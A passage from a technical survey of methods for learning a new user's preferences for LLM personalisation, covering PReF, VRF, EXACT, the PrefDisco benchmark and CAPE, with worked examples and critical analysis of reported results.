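where diag lists the entries on the diagonal. The uncertainty about formality has fallen to 0.8, while the uncertainty about length is still 1. The top eigenvector is now (0, 1), so the next two answers should differ in length and be equally formal. That question scores 1, and a second one about formality would score about 0.89. Strictly, PReF recalculates the slope after fitting the reply. The formality weight moves to about 0.40 in one direction or the other, and 1.25 becomes 1.24, which doesn't affect the choice.

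PReF's next question would have been about length whichever answer the user had picked. Replies affect its questions only through the slopes, whereas in AMPLe each reply determines where the next question splits the possibilities. A question can also involve several dimensions at once. If the first pair had differed by 0.8 in formality and 0.6 in length, the next would differ by −0.6 and 0.8, so the user would choose between a longer, less formal answer and a shorter, more formal one. PReF produces such a pair by steering a language model to write one answer whose scores equal half the eigenvector and another whose scores equal minus half.

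Because the score grows with the size of the differences, PReF, unlike AMPLe, favours clear contrasts. Its weakness is that the score doesn't account for whether the system can already predict the reply. Suppose the estimated weights are 3 for formality and 0 for length. The user will pick the more formal of two answers about 95% of the time, so each question about formality adds only 0.045 to H, while a question about length adds 0.25. To keep the two entries equal, PReF would ask more than five questions about formality for each one about length. The replies about formality are still useful, because the exact strength of a preference matters when two dimensions conflict. But information gain accounts for predictability and would favour the questions about length.

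### Results with simulated users

The first stage requires many people to judge the same pairs of answers, and most public datasets lack this overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate the judges. In their Attributes dataset, each of 84 simulated users has two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as formal or informal and humorous or serious, and judges 100 pairs of answers. The other dataset starts from PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from about 1,500 real people. The descriptions of those people are real, but GPT-4o made the roughly 110,000 choices from which PReF learned, so every result in this part of the section relies on synthetic annotations.

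With fewer than ten replies from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices better than a single reward model shared by all users. Its AUC was 10 to 15 points higher, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction 100%. Separate reward models for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. PReF did as well with 15 actively selected comparisons as with more than 40 random ones. On the PRISM data, with 40 replies per user, adding base functions beyond the sixth helped little. The SVD of the training table showed a bend at about the same number, so designers may be able to choose the number of dimensions from that table.

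Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with two other systems that learn about users from comparisons. VPL (Variational Preference Learning) uses a neural network to compress a user's replies into a short list of numbers, which a reward model takes as an extra input. PAL (Pluralistic Alignment) represents each user as an ideal point and gives higher scores to answers closer to it, which in principle suits someone who wants one joke but not five. The table shows the results on the Attributes dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures AUC in the paper's text but win rates in the caption.

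| | After 5 replies | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF after five replies but then stops improving. VPL can also select questions by information gain, which let it reach the same performance with half as many questions in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), though not in the language-model experiments. PAL's low scores should be interpreted cautiously. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that the original version stores weights only for users seen during training, so its results for new users depend partly on how experimenters adapt it.

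Users can also write down what they want. Each PRISM participant had written a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model about how to answer them. Answers that followed these prompts beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, according to a language-model judge. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five replies and 80.2% after ten. This comparison probably favours PReF, because it learned from choices that GPT-4o made using each person's whole description. That description included the prompt, but also the person's age, values and ratings of qualities such as creativity. The result shows that comparisons can reveal more about a simulated person than the prompt contains, but a real person might still do better with a well-written prompt.

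### The test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each judged 30 pairs of answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's judgements to estimate their weights, using base functions learned from the synthetic Attributes data. Each of the other 15 pairs contained an answer from GPT-4o and a version that GPT-4o had revised to suit the estimated profile. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. They preferred the revised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

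The result suggests that dimensions learned from simulated people can carry over to real ones, but it is unclear how much of the 67% comes from personalisation. A revision might improve an answer for almost anyone, and these volunteers may have had similar tastes. Showing each volunteer some answers revised for a different volunteer would have been a useful control. No group answered randomly chosen questions, so the advantage of active selection remains untested on people. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about. The appendix breaks the results down for 25 participants rather than 28 and doesn't explain the difference. *PRISM-X* (2026) later ran a larger test of personalised training with human and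 simulated users.

### Planning the questions in advance

Replies affect PReF's questions only through the slopes, so a designer might choose all the questions before the user answers any. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, provides methods for this. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) applied it to image generators, with users choosing the best of several images.

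Their method, ED-PBRL, uses the same kind of evidence matrix as PReF but scores the whole set of questions together. One version minimises the sum of the uncertainties, which are the diagonal entries of the inverse matrix. In the example above, asking once about formality and once about length gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while asking twice about formality gives about 0.67 + 1 = 1.67, so the method chooses one question about each. The slopes depend on weights that are still unknown, so the method assumes that the user is equally likely to pick any of the options. Under this assumption, the best set of questions has options that differ widely and in many directions. Schacht and colleagues optimise the probabilities with which several prompt generators pick their words, instead of searching through every possible set of prompts. In this version of the problem, any local optimum is also the best solution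 overall, so a standard algorithm can find it.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini acted as users with ten tastes, such as watercolour, noir and cyberpunk, and picked the best of four images at each step. The learned weights predicted about 60% of its later choices, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy held up when the system had less data, but fell with random questions. However, even the smallest training set contained 60 choices, far more than the 15 that PReF asked of its volunteers. The experiments also involved no human participants and compared the method only with random questions.

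A fixed plan needs no calculation between replies, so designers could send it as a questionnaire. It works best when preferences are weak, because strong preferences make many replies predictable and so less informative than the plan assumes. Schacht and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that collects replies in batches and uses the updated weights to plan the next batch.

### Carrying uncertainty about the user

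PReF uses its measure of uncertainty to choose questions but not to score responses, so a user who has given three replies gets as definite a profile as one who has given thirty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called VRF, which represents each user as a bell-shaped probability distribution. The centre of the distribution is the best estimate of the user's taste, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

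A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a distribution with its own centre and width. VRF combines these into one distribution for the user, giving more influence to the narrower ones. In one illustration, the combined width is 0.24 for a user with 19 consistent comparisons and 0.75 for a user with three. However, this width depends on the widths of the individual comparisons and not on whether their centres agree, so two contradictory comparisons can give the same estimated uncertainty as two consistent ones. Each base function also has a distribution, and the user's weight on it is larger when that distribution is close to the user's in both centre and width. During training, VRF learns less from a pair when the base functions with large weights for the user disagree about it.

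Lee and colleagues also tested PReF, with less favourable results than those in its own paper. They used PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users whose choices follow random mixtures of ten reward models. When the users were most diverse, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for people in its training data. For new people, who each supplied nine comparisons, it predicted only 81.1%, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary reward model that ignored identity and 95.1% for VRF. PReF initially treats each new user as indifferent, whereas VRF also uses patterns from the training population, which probably helps when data is scarce. The test gave PReF a fixed set of comparisons, so it couldn't choose its own questions, which is one of its main advantages.

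The differences are much smaller on choices made by real people. On the original PRISM ratings, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices on average and the ordinary reward model 60.1%. On human judgements of Reddit summaries, the figures were at best 62.9% and 60.9%. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports worse results for the earlier systems on PRISM. With the same 8-billion-parameter language model, VPL scored 58.3% and PAL 56.7%, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model. Systems that do very well on simulated users, whose preferences have the structure the systems assume, have so far shown little improvement over ordinary reward models on real people.

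VRF does not choose questions, but it calculates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the comparisons, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for PReF. A future system could use the width of the user's distribution to decide what to ask next.

### Named attributes that change with the request

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) went back to named dimensions and dropped the numerical weights. It uses a list of 42 words, including "formal", "concise", "empathetic" and "utilitarian". For each past comparison, it looks for the three words that, when added to the request, most increase the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Trying every set of three would take 11,480 tests. EXACT takes 123 because it picks the best single word, then the best second word to add, then the best third. When checked against the full search, this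 method reached 90% to 97% of the best possible score.

When the user makes a new request, EXACT finds the most similar past request and reuses that request's three words, rather than averaging the words from all past requests into one profile. Yu and colleagues designed it this way because they found that one person's style preferences could change from one request to the next. One user preferred numbered steps when asking how to cook lasagne but flowing prose when asking for last-minute study tips. Another wanted the model to ask questions before writing a poem about a cat, but preferred a direct answer on whether people should eat meat.

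Single comparisons like these are weak evidence of a change in style. The rejected lasagne answer said only that there were many great recipes, so the user may have just wanted a recipe. Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing EXACT with a version that used the same three words for every request. Depending on the language model, the words from similar requests helped with 61% to 66% of test comparisons and the fixed words with 54% to 57%. But it is unclear from the description whether the fixed words came from the user's whole history or from a single high-scoring comparison, which would make them easier to beat. Each run also included only ten users per dataset.

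The finding is a bigger problem for a fixed list of words than for PReF. PReF's scoring functions take the request as an input, so they could learn that people who like structure want it more in recipes than in advice, but only if that pattern is common in the training data. If a user's preferences change between requests in a way peculiar to that person, a fixed set of weights will not capture the change. EXACT can detect it from one past comparison, but can just as easily treat a careless choice as a preference.

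### Learned or named dimensions

Learned dimensions are appealing because they might capture something designers never thought of, but PReF's experiments don't yet show that they do. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main patterns in the base functions learned from the Attributes data, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These closely match traits the experimenters had written into the simulated users. This is a good check that factorisation can recover a known structure, but discovering an unknown one would require choices by real people.

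Learned dimensions may also add little once a model knows something about the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had a model write many drafts with the user's profile in the prompt, then compared ways of picking the best one. Most of the personalisation came from the prompt. A simple ranker that used no comparisons from the user matched VPL, which outperformed PReF and the other factorisation systems tested.

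Named attributes are easier for users to understand. A user can object to "formal, concise" in their profile, but can't do much with a weight of −0.7 on the fourth base function. GPT-4's labels help, but they are guesses based on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Training can make learned dimensions clearer. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) examined reward models made of several specialised parts and found that conventional training mixed different subjects within each part. Training that encouraged the model to use fewer, more distinct parts raised a measure of their purity from 60.8% to 84.8% and improved personalisation. Names can also mislead. EXACT gave one user the words "humor", "easy" and "old-fashioned" because they made a preferred answer more probable, but the user might not recognise the description.

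The two approaches also need different data. AMPLe needs a scoring function for each dimension, and EXACT needs a list of words and, in its tests on PRISM, about 16 past comparisons per user. Neither needs other people's choices. PReF needs only 10 to 20 comparisons from a new user, but many people must first have judged the same answers. Real people would need about 900 hours to make the 110,000 choices in its larger dataset, at half a minute each. A large developer could pay for that, and the result would show whether people's preferences fit a few shared dimensions. Until someone collects such data, designers who can already name what their users disagree about have little reason to learn the dimensions from simulated choices.

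## PrefDisco: a test of whether models ask users useful questions

A comparison query gives the system at most one bit, but the reply to a direct question can contain much more. If the assistant in the back-pain example asked whether the user had medical training, the reply would probably reveal the user's preferences on several dimensions at once, and the user wouldn't have to read two full answers first. But the assistant has to work out which questions are worth asking, then interpret replies written in ordinary language. Language models can attempt both, and two early experiments tested them with real people.

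### Interviews by GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted, a method they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The study covered three topics: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. They divided 388 participants into groups of 20 to 30. In some groups GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, such as which hobbies a person enjoyed and why. In others it asked yes-or-no questions, or made up an example and asked for a verdict on it. Participants in the comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the first topic, rated existing news articles. After five minutes, everyone judged a fixed set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements.

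In the final version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) reported that for articles and email addresses, open-ended questions led to better predictions than any comparison method. For the bread question, they did about as well as written descriptions. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description.

These results are a reason not to rely on users to write down what they want. For email addresses, predictions based on participants' own descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the participants, though the difference may be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

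GPT-4 chose its questions without an explicit record of which of the user's preferences were still uncertain. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) added one in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that readers might care about. A separate Bayesian model keeps a posterior over the user's weights on those features and uses information gain to choose a comparison between two pairs of them. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into words and adds an example of each option. The user might have to choose between a light article about science and a serious one about politics.

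Handa and colleagues tested OPEN and competing methods on six groups of 39 to 48 people. After five minutes of questions, each person chose between articles in 15 pairs taken from the *New York Times*. OPEN predicted these choices best overall. Its Bayesian model made better predictions than GPT-4 did from the same replies, and its comparison questions led to better predictions than those GPT-4 devised alone. However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison. OPEN's Bayesian model couldn't use free-form replies, so the system gave up the most informative questions to make better predictions from the replies it could use. One participant interviewed by GPT-4, though, complained that the chatbot "continued to ask the same exact question".

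Both experiments measured how well a system could predict people's choices after researchers had told it to interview them. They didn't show whether a model answering someone's own question could identify what to ask, or whether its answer would improve as a result.

### How PrefDisco works

Li, Bose and colleagues designed *PrefDisco* in 2025 to test whether models ask users useful questions. The model has no history to consult and can find out what the user wants only by asking. Other benchmarks give the model the user's wishes in some form. For example, *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) places them in a long conversation history and tests whether the model follows them.

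Li, Bose and colleagues started from ten existing benchmarks with known answers, ranging from competition mathematics and medical exam questions to everyday social situations. They took 100 problems from each benchmark and paired every problem with ten of 100 invented people with ages, occupations and personality traits. For each pairing, a language model chose the relevant dimensions and filled in a separate profile. Writing a new profile for each problem fits the evidence from EXACT that a user's style preferences can change between requests.

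Each model answers every problem under three conditions. In the first, it sees only the problem and gives a generic answer. In the second, it is told to find out what the user wants in a conversation of up to five turns, and the simulated user volunteers nothing. In the third, it receives the user's full profile at the start. GPT-4.1 grades how well the final answer meets each wish on a scale from 1 to 5, and the alignment score is the weighted average of these grades.

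### One score by hand

One of the invented users is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, who needs help with a percentage problem about dancers at a school party. Her profile lists 23 preferences, including clear steps, visual explanations, reassurance and comparisons with gardening. The table shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku did under each condition. The judge gave only grades of 5, 3 and 1 in this case, so each row shows the share of the total weight that received each grade.

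| | Graded 5 | Graded 3 | Graded 1 | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | 29.3% | 32.6% | 38.0% | 2.82 |
| Answer after two questions | 18.5% | 41.3% | 40.2% | 2.56 |
| Answer with the full profile | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 4.06 |

The generic answer's score is 0.293 × 5 + 0.326 × 3 + 0.380 × 1 = 2.82. To compare models, Li, Bose and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 means no better than the generic answer and 100 means as good as knowing the profile. Here the rescaled score is

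100 × (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82) = −21.

The model first asked Lan whether she wanted a step-by-step solution, which the generic answer had already provided. It then asked her to confirm the percentages in the problem, which had nothing to do with her preferences. The model went on to write another step-by-step solution, which lost marks because it explained the steps less fully than the generic answer and left out the check at the end. When given her full profile, the model greeted her in Vietnamese and compared the students to flowers in a bouquet.

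Lan's eight most important wishes each have 5.4% of the weight in the profile, so five questions about one wish each would cover at most 27% of the total. To cover more, a model has to ask broader questions or infer some wishes from others.

### What 21 models did

Li, Bose and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29.0%, the answers models gave after asking questions suited users worse than generic answers did. In its discussion, *PrefDisco* calls this the share of personalisation attempts that did worse, but it is a share of model-task combinations rather than individual conversations. The 61 include every combination that scored below zero, six of which were within one point of zero. An earlier version of *PrefDisco*, with 22 models, reported 42.6%, so the figure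 seems to depend a good deal on the models and the set-up.

The highest rescaled score was only 40, from Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. So no model on any task gained half of what it would have gained from knowing the profile. Newer models were not reliably better at asking questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved on its generic answers in all ten tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only five.

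Models asked few questions, although the conversation could last five turns. *PrefDisco* gives the average as 1.42 in the introduction and 1.48 in the results. Models that asked more tended to score higher (r = 0.445), but each extra question was associated with a gain about four times as large for Google's models as for Anthropic's. This difference suggests that the quality of the questions matters as well as the number.

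Li, Bose and colleagues tested whether asking more questions helps by making models ask exactly two, four or eight. More questions improved alignment on commonsense and social problems but reduced it on mathematics and materials science. The overall correlation doesn't show this large difference between subjects.

### Why accuracy fell

Trying to suit the user also made models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems when giving generic answers, 61.8% when they had the user's full profile, and 60.1% when they had to ask the user questions. About two thirds of the loss was therefore already present when models had the profile and asked nothing. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. It fell by 3.5% on mathematics as a whole and rose by 3.1% on social reasoning.

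Li, Bose and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer by whatever method works best. The model may come to rely on a narrow set of methods, and so be more likely to make mistakes when a user needs a solution that avoids them, such as one without calculus. On this account, personalising an answer can change the reasoning as well as the wording.

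This account is plausible, but the paper presents it as a conjecture, and its experiments don't compare models before and after such training. The account also doesn't easily explain why o4-mini, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, improved its alignment on all ten tasks. Alignment didn't fall on every mathematics task, either. On AIME, 16 of the 21 models suited users better after asking questions, nearly as many as the 17 on the social reasoning task. The contrast between mathematics and social reasoning is therefore clearer in accuracy than in alignment.

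A simpler explanation is that models make more mistakes when they solve a hard problem while trying to satisfy about 20 stylistic preferences. Researchers could test this by letting the model solve the problem first and then rewrite the solution for the user. If accuracy recovered, designers could avoid most of the loss without retraining the model.

### How far to trust the alignment score

Language models wrote the personas, profiles and grading criteria, played the users, and graded the answers. Li, Bose and colleagues checked one part of this with people. Three computer science graduate students judged the relevance of 20 dimensions in each of 20 scenarios, ten that the language model had classed as relevant and ten as irrelevant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.463, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement, and some disagreement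 is natural on such a subjective question, but it means that someone else would have drawn up a different list of what a user cares about.

A more worrying figure from this check is the 61.5% that the appendix gives as the annotators' average agreement with their own majority vote. That is impossible, because when three people each answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't be below 66.7%. The main text could instead mean that the language model's choices matched the human majority 61.5% of the time, which would make more sense. If so, the model did only somewhat better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

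The grades can also be inconsistent. Lan wanted connections to real life and to her own work. Both answers were about the same party, but the judge gave the generic answer the lowest grade on both preferences and the later answer a 3 on both, on the grounds that a party with dancers might relate to event planning. Those two grades added about 0.17 to the later score, which is large compared with the total difference of 0.26. Averaging over 1,000 scenarios per task should remove much of this noise, but it would not remove a consistent bias in the judge's grades.

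The score for answers written with the full profile also needs careful interpretation, because the model sees the same list of preferences that the judge marks against. A high score shows that the model can follow the list, but not that a real user would like the answer, since no real users rated these answers. A real flower arranger, for example, might find algebra about bouquets charming or patronising.

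Other experiments give some reason to doubt that models can replace people here. In the GATE experiments, Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people. It imitated human participants well on articles and email addresses but not on the bread question. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a personalised research assistant that did well with simulated users and model judges, but interviews with real users revealed nine kinds of error that the judges could not detect.

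*PrefDisco* is more reliable when it compares conditions for the same model, because it uses the same judge and profiles for each. The finding that models ask few questions, and often about the wrong things, also depends little on the grading, since the questions can be counted and read. But the benchmark covers only how an answer is written. Li, Bose and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test for sycophancy or the possible harm from too much personalisation.

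### Later models and training to ask

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a related problem. Its simulated users have a history, unlike in a cold start, but the history may be out of date. A user who once said she preferred savoury food might later mention exploring local bakeries. The assistant can act on the old preference, ask about it, check whether it still holds, or offer options that allow for both.

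Dey and colleagues first asked people which replies they preferred, collecting about 1,500 judgements in five languages. When a preference was well established, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When the preference had become uncertain, they chose that reply 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split almost evenly between replies that asked, checked or offered options.

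The models adapted much less. When preferences were established, 83.1% of their replies used an approach that people found acceptable. This fell to 36.9% when preferences were uncertain, and even the best model, GPT-5.4, reached only 62%. Most replies in these cases mainly acted on the old preference. Yet when the models had to pick from four replies to users with uncertain preferences, they chose an acceptable one 82.4% of the time. When told which approach to use, they carried it out correctly on 95% of turns. The models could recognise and write a good question, but they usually didn't decide to ask one.

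These figures may understate how satisfied users would be with the models. Dey and colleagues classified each reply by its main approach, so a reply that made a suggestion and ended with a question could count as a failure even though many users might be happy with it. The results can't be compared directly with *PrefDisco*'s to measure progress, because the tasks and scoring differ, but they do show that stronger models still tended not to ask questions.

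Better instructions helped little. Dey and colleagues tried methods such as explaining the approaches, giving examples, and having the models reason step by step about the user's preference. These changes tended to make models more cautious with everyone, including users whose preferences were clear.

Training worked better. Standard reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable approaches in four smaller open models from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward based on the models' internal activity. A small classifier uses that activity to predict which approach the model is about to take, and the reward is higher when the predicted approach matches what people preferred in the same situation. The share rose to 65.5%, a substantial improvement, although GPT-5.4 scored 73% without the extra training, and language models again did the grading.

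Other methods teach models to ask about unclear requests. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method in which the model tries several questions on simulated users and learns to prefer those that lead to the most accurate final answers. It also learns to skip the question when it already has enough information, whereas simply rewarding questions could teach it to ask unnecessary ones. Another method trains a model to uncover a user's preferences gradually, an idea borrowed from diffusion models, the image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step.

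Training a model to ask questions may not be the most efficient approach when many people's profiles are available. Bose and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning did worse on *PrefDisco*'s problems than CAPE, a much smaller system that calculates which question to ask next.

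## CAPE: five questions and a model of how preferences go together

A user's answer to one question is evidence about several dimensions because preferences tend to go together. Someone who wants a detailed explanation, for example, often wants worked examples too. CAPE (Cold start Adaptive Preference Elicitation with Priors), which Bose and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, first learns from many users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user five direct questions, uses these patterns to infer the preferences it didn't ask about, and passes the whole profile to a language model that writes the response.

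An earlier version, called Pep, appeared in February 2026. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* with the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen. The other is a marathon runner who wants fast relief before a race the next day. The pregnant woman may not know that ibuprofen is a risk, so the assistant can't expect her to mention her pregnancy and has to ask. But 20 to 30 dimensions could matter for a single request, and each user cares about only two to four of them. If a user cares about three out of 20, five random questions will on average cover fewer than one of those three.

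### Two models of the population

CAPE can describe the population in two ways. The first is a mixture of user types. Each type has its own probabilities of giving each reply, and the system keeps a posterior over which type the new user belongs to. When the user gives reply v to a question about dimension c, the probability of each type z changes by Bayes' rule:

new P(z) ∝ P(z) · P(v | c, z).

To predict the reply on a dimension it hasn't asked about, the system averages the types' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable types.

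The second is Bayesian linear regression, which has a separate equation for each dimension:

v_c = β_c · z + noise.

Here z records, for each of the other 14 dimensions, whether the user has replied so far and what the reply was, which makes 28 inputs. With a constant, each equation has 29 weights, so the roughly 400 dimensions in the experiments need about 12,000 weights in total. The language model that Bose and colleagues trained for comparison has eight billion parameters.

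Suppose replies run from 0 (strongly avoid) to 1 (strongly want), and the system has learned this equation (the numbers are invented):

formal definitions = 0.5 + 0.35 × (has the user replied about conversational tone?) − 0.7 × (the reply).

The prediction is 0.5 before the user replies. It falls to 0.15 if the user strongly wants a conversational tone and rises to 0.85 if the user strongly dislikes one. Without the first input, the system would treat a missing reply as strong dislike, because it records both as 0.

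The regression weights have probability distributions, but the system learns these in advance and doesn't change them for the new user. A reply only fills in two more inputs. Even so, the regression outperformed the mixture of types in all four subjects that Bose and colleagues tested, and they used it for all their main results. This may be because the regression can learn a separate relationship between each pair of dimensions, while the mixture represents all of these relationships through a limited number of types. But the mixture is easier to work through by hand and shows more clearly why some questions are better than others.

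### Uncertainty and information gain

Suppose half of users are a formal type and half are a casual type. The system can ask a user about formal definitions, technical terms or a closing summary. It also has to predict, without asking directly, whether the user wants comprehensive coverage, which 80% of the formal type and 20% of the casual type want.

| Question about | Formal type says yes | Casual type says yes | Uncertainty about the reply | Information gain | Chance of formal type after a yes | Chance of wanting comprehensive coverage after a yes |
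|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definitions | 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% | 74% |
| Technical terms | 90% | 20% | 0.99 bits | 0.40 bits | 82% | 69% |
| Closing summary | 60% | 40% | 1.00 bit | 0.03 bits | 60% | 56% |

The system puts the probability of a yes at one half for both formal definitions and the closing summary, so a rule that asks about the most uncertain dimension ranks the two questions equally. Information gain ranks them differently because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the user's type is known. This gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for formal definitions and 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits for the closing summary. People of both types are divided about closing summaries, so a reply reveals little about the user's other preferences. The uncertainty rule would still choose the summary question over the one about technical terms, although the question about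 technical terms is more than ten times as informative about the user's type.

If the user says yes to formal definitions, the chance that they are of the formal type is 90%. The chance that they want comprehensive coverage is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, up from 0.50, although the system never asked about coverage. A second question that splits the types 90 to 10 would gain only 0.21 bits, because the system can now mostly predict the reply. If the user answered no to it, the probabilities would return to 50–50.

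With the regression, CAPE instead calculates information gain by adding up how much it expects the variance of its other predictions to fall. That variance comes partly from uncertainty about the weights and partly from a noise term. In Bose and colleagues' formula, the noise term is the same however many replies the user has given, so the score reflects only the uncertainty about the weights. That uncertainty depends largely on how much training data the system had for similar sets of replies. This could make information gain less useful with the regression than in the two-type example.

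Information gain also doesn't measure what is at stake. Suppose 3% of the people who ask about headaches are pregnant. The system can already predict the reply to a question about pregnancy, so the question yields at most 0.19 bits and ranks below the one about formal definitions. An assistant should still ask about pregnancy, because a wrong guess could do harm. CAPE's experiments cover only how answers are explained and presented, so they don't test cases like this.

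### Most of the gain came before the first question

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of *PrefDisco*'s subjects: medical exam questions (MedQA), competition mathematics (AIME), social situations (SocialIQA) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). They paired each problem with 50 simulated users. To concentrate on less common preferences, they removed dimensions that appeared in at least 10% of the problems. They also removed dimensions that three or fewer users cared about. CAPE learned from 80% of the problems and was tested on the other 20%. For each problem, it considered the 15 most relevant dimensions and asked about five. The simulated users replied with a rating from 1 to 5 or said they had no strong preference.

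The table shows each method's share of the attainable gain, which is *PrefDisco*'s rescaled alignment score. The first two methods and reinforcement learning used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. CollabLLM is a version of that model trained to be more interactive in conversation generally. The population-average method asks no questions and gives the language model the average profile.

| | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA | Mean |
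|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scores 80.8% on average, against 68.5% for reinforcement learning, but the population average is a more informative comparison. It scores 72% to 82% without asking the user anything. CAPE's five questions add 4.2 to 5.8 points, so about 94% of CAPE's average score was available before the first question. In three of the four subjects, the population average also beats the model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions.

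An average profile probably does this well because the simulated users want many of the same things. Le Thi Lan, the flower arranger from *PrefDisco*, has 23 preferences, 19 of them rated 4 or 5 out of 5. If other profiles are similar, an answer with a fair amount of everything will suit most users. Bose and colleagues had already removed the most common dimensions, which should have made the average profile less useful.

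A designer who already has thousands of complete profiles can use their average as a simple alternative to CAPE. Five questions before every answer would annoy many users, and a gain of five points may not be worth it. People with unusual wishes could still gain much more than five points, because an average profile serves them worst.

Bose and colleagues also report that CAPE needs fewer questions than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. The conference abstract gives a factor of three to five. The detailed results give 2.5 on AIME, seven on MedQA and more than 15 on SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, where reinforcement learning with 15 questions scored lower than CAPE with one. But on those last two subjects reinforcement learning also scored well below the population average, so CAPE was ahead before asking any questions.

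### Random questions worked almost as well

Bose and colleagues removed parts of CAPE to see where the remaining gain came from. Without the learned correlations, the score stayed close to the population average, however many questions the system asked. With the correlations, five actively selected questions closed 24% of the gap and five random questions closed 21%. Active selection with five questions did as well as random selection with six.

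This advantage is small in the raw grades. On the judge's five-point scale, choosing questions at random scored only 0.01 lower than the best selection rule in every subject, and repeated runs of the same method differed by at least that much. Information gain was also not clearly better than picking the most uncertain dimension. On validation data, some form of the uncertainty rule did best in three subjects, and information gain did best only in CommonsenseQA.

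This contrasts with PReF, where active selection cut the number of comparisons by more than half. In PReF, a random pair of answers may not differ in any way that matters to the user. In CAPE, even a random question concerns one of the 15 dimensions most relevant to the problem, and five questions cover a third of them. CAPE then uses the correlations between preferences to infer the rest from the user's replies. Bose and colleagues expect the choice of questions to matter more when the system can ask about only a small fraction of the dimensions, when a few dimensions matter far more than others, or when the model of the population is weaker.

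They also measured how often the system's next question changed when two users gave different replies to the same question. CAPE's next question changed 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning. However, on AIME and SocialIQA, CAPE chose questions partly at random, favouring uncertain dimensions, so some would have changed even if the replies had been identical. Changing questions is also of little use by itself. On AIME, CollabLLM changed its questions more often than CAPE but achieved only 26.4% of the attainable gain, because it moved between general topics such as the user's background and how they liked to learn.

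### Why the trained questioner stopped listening

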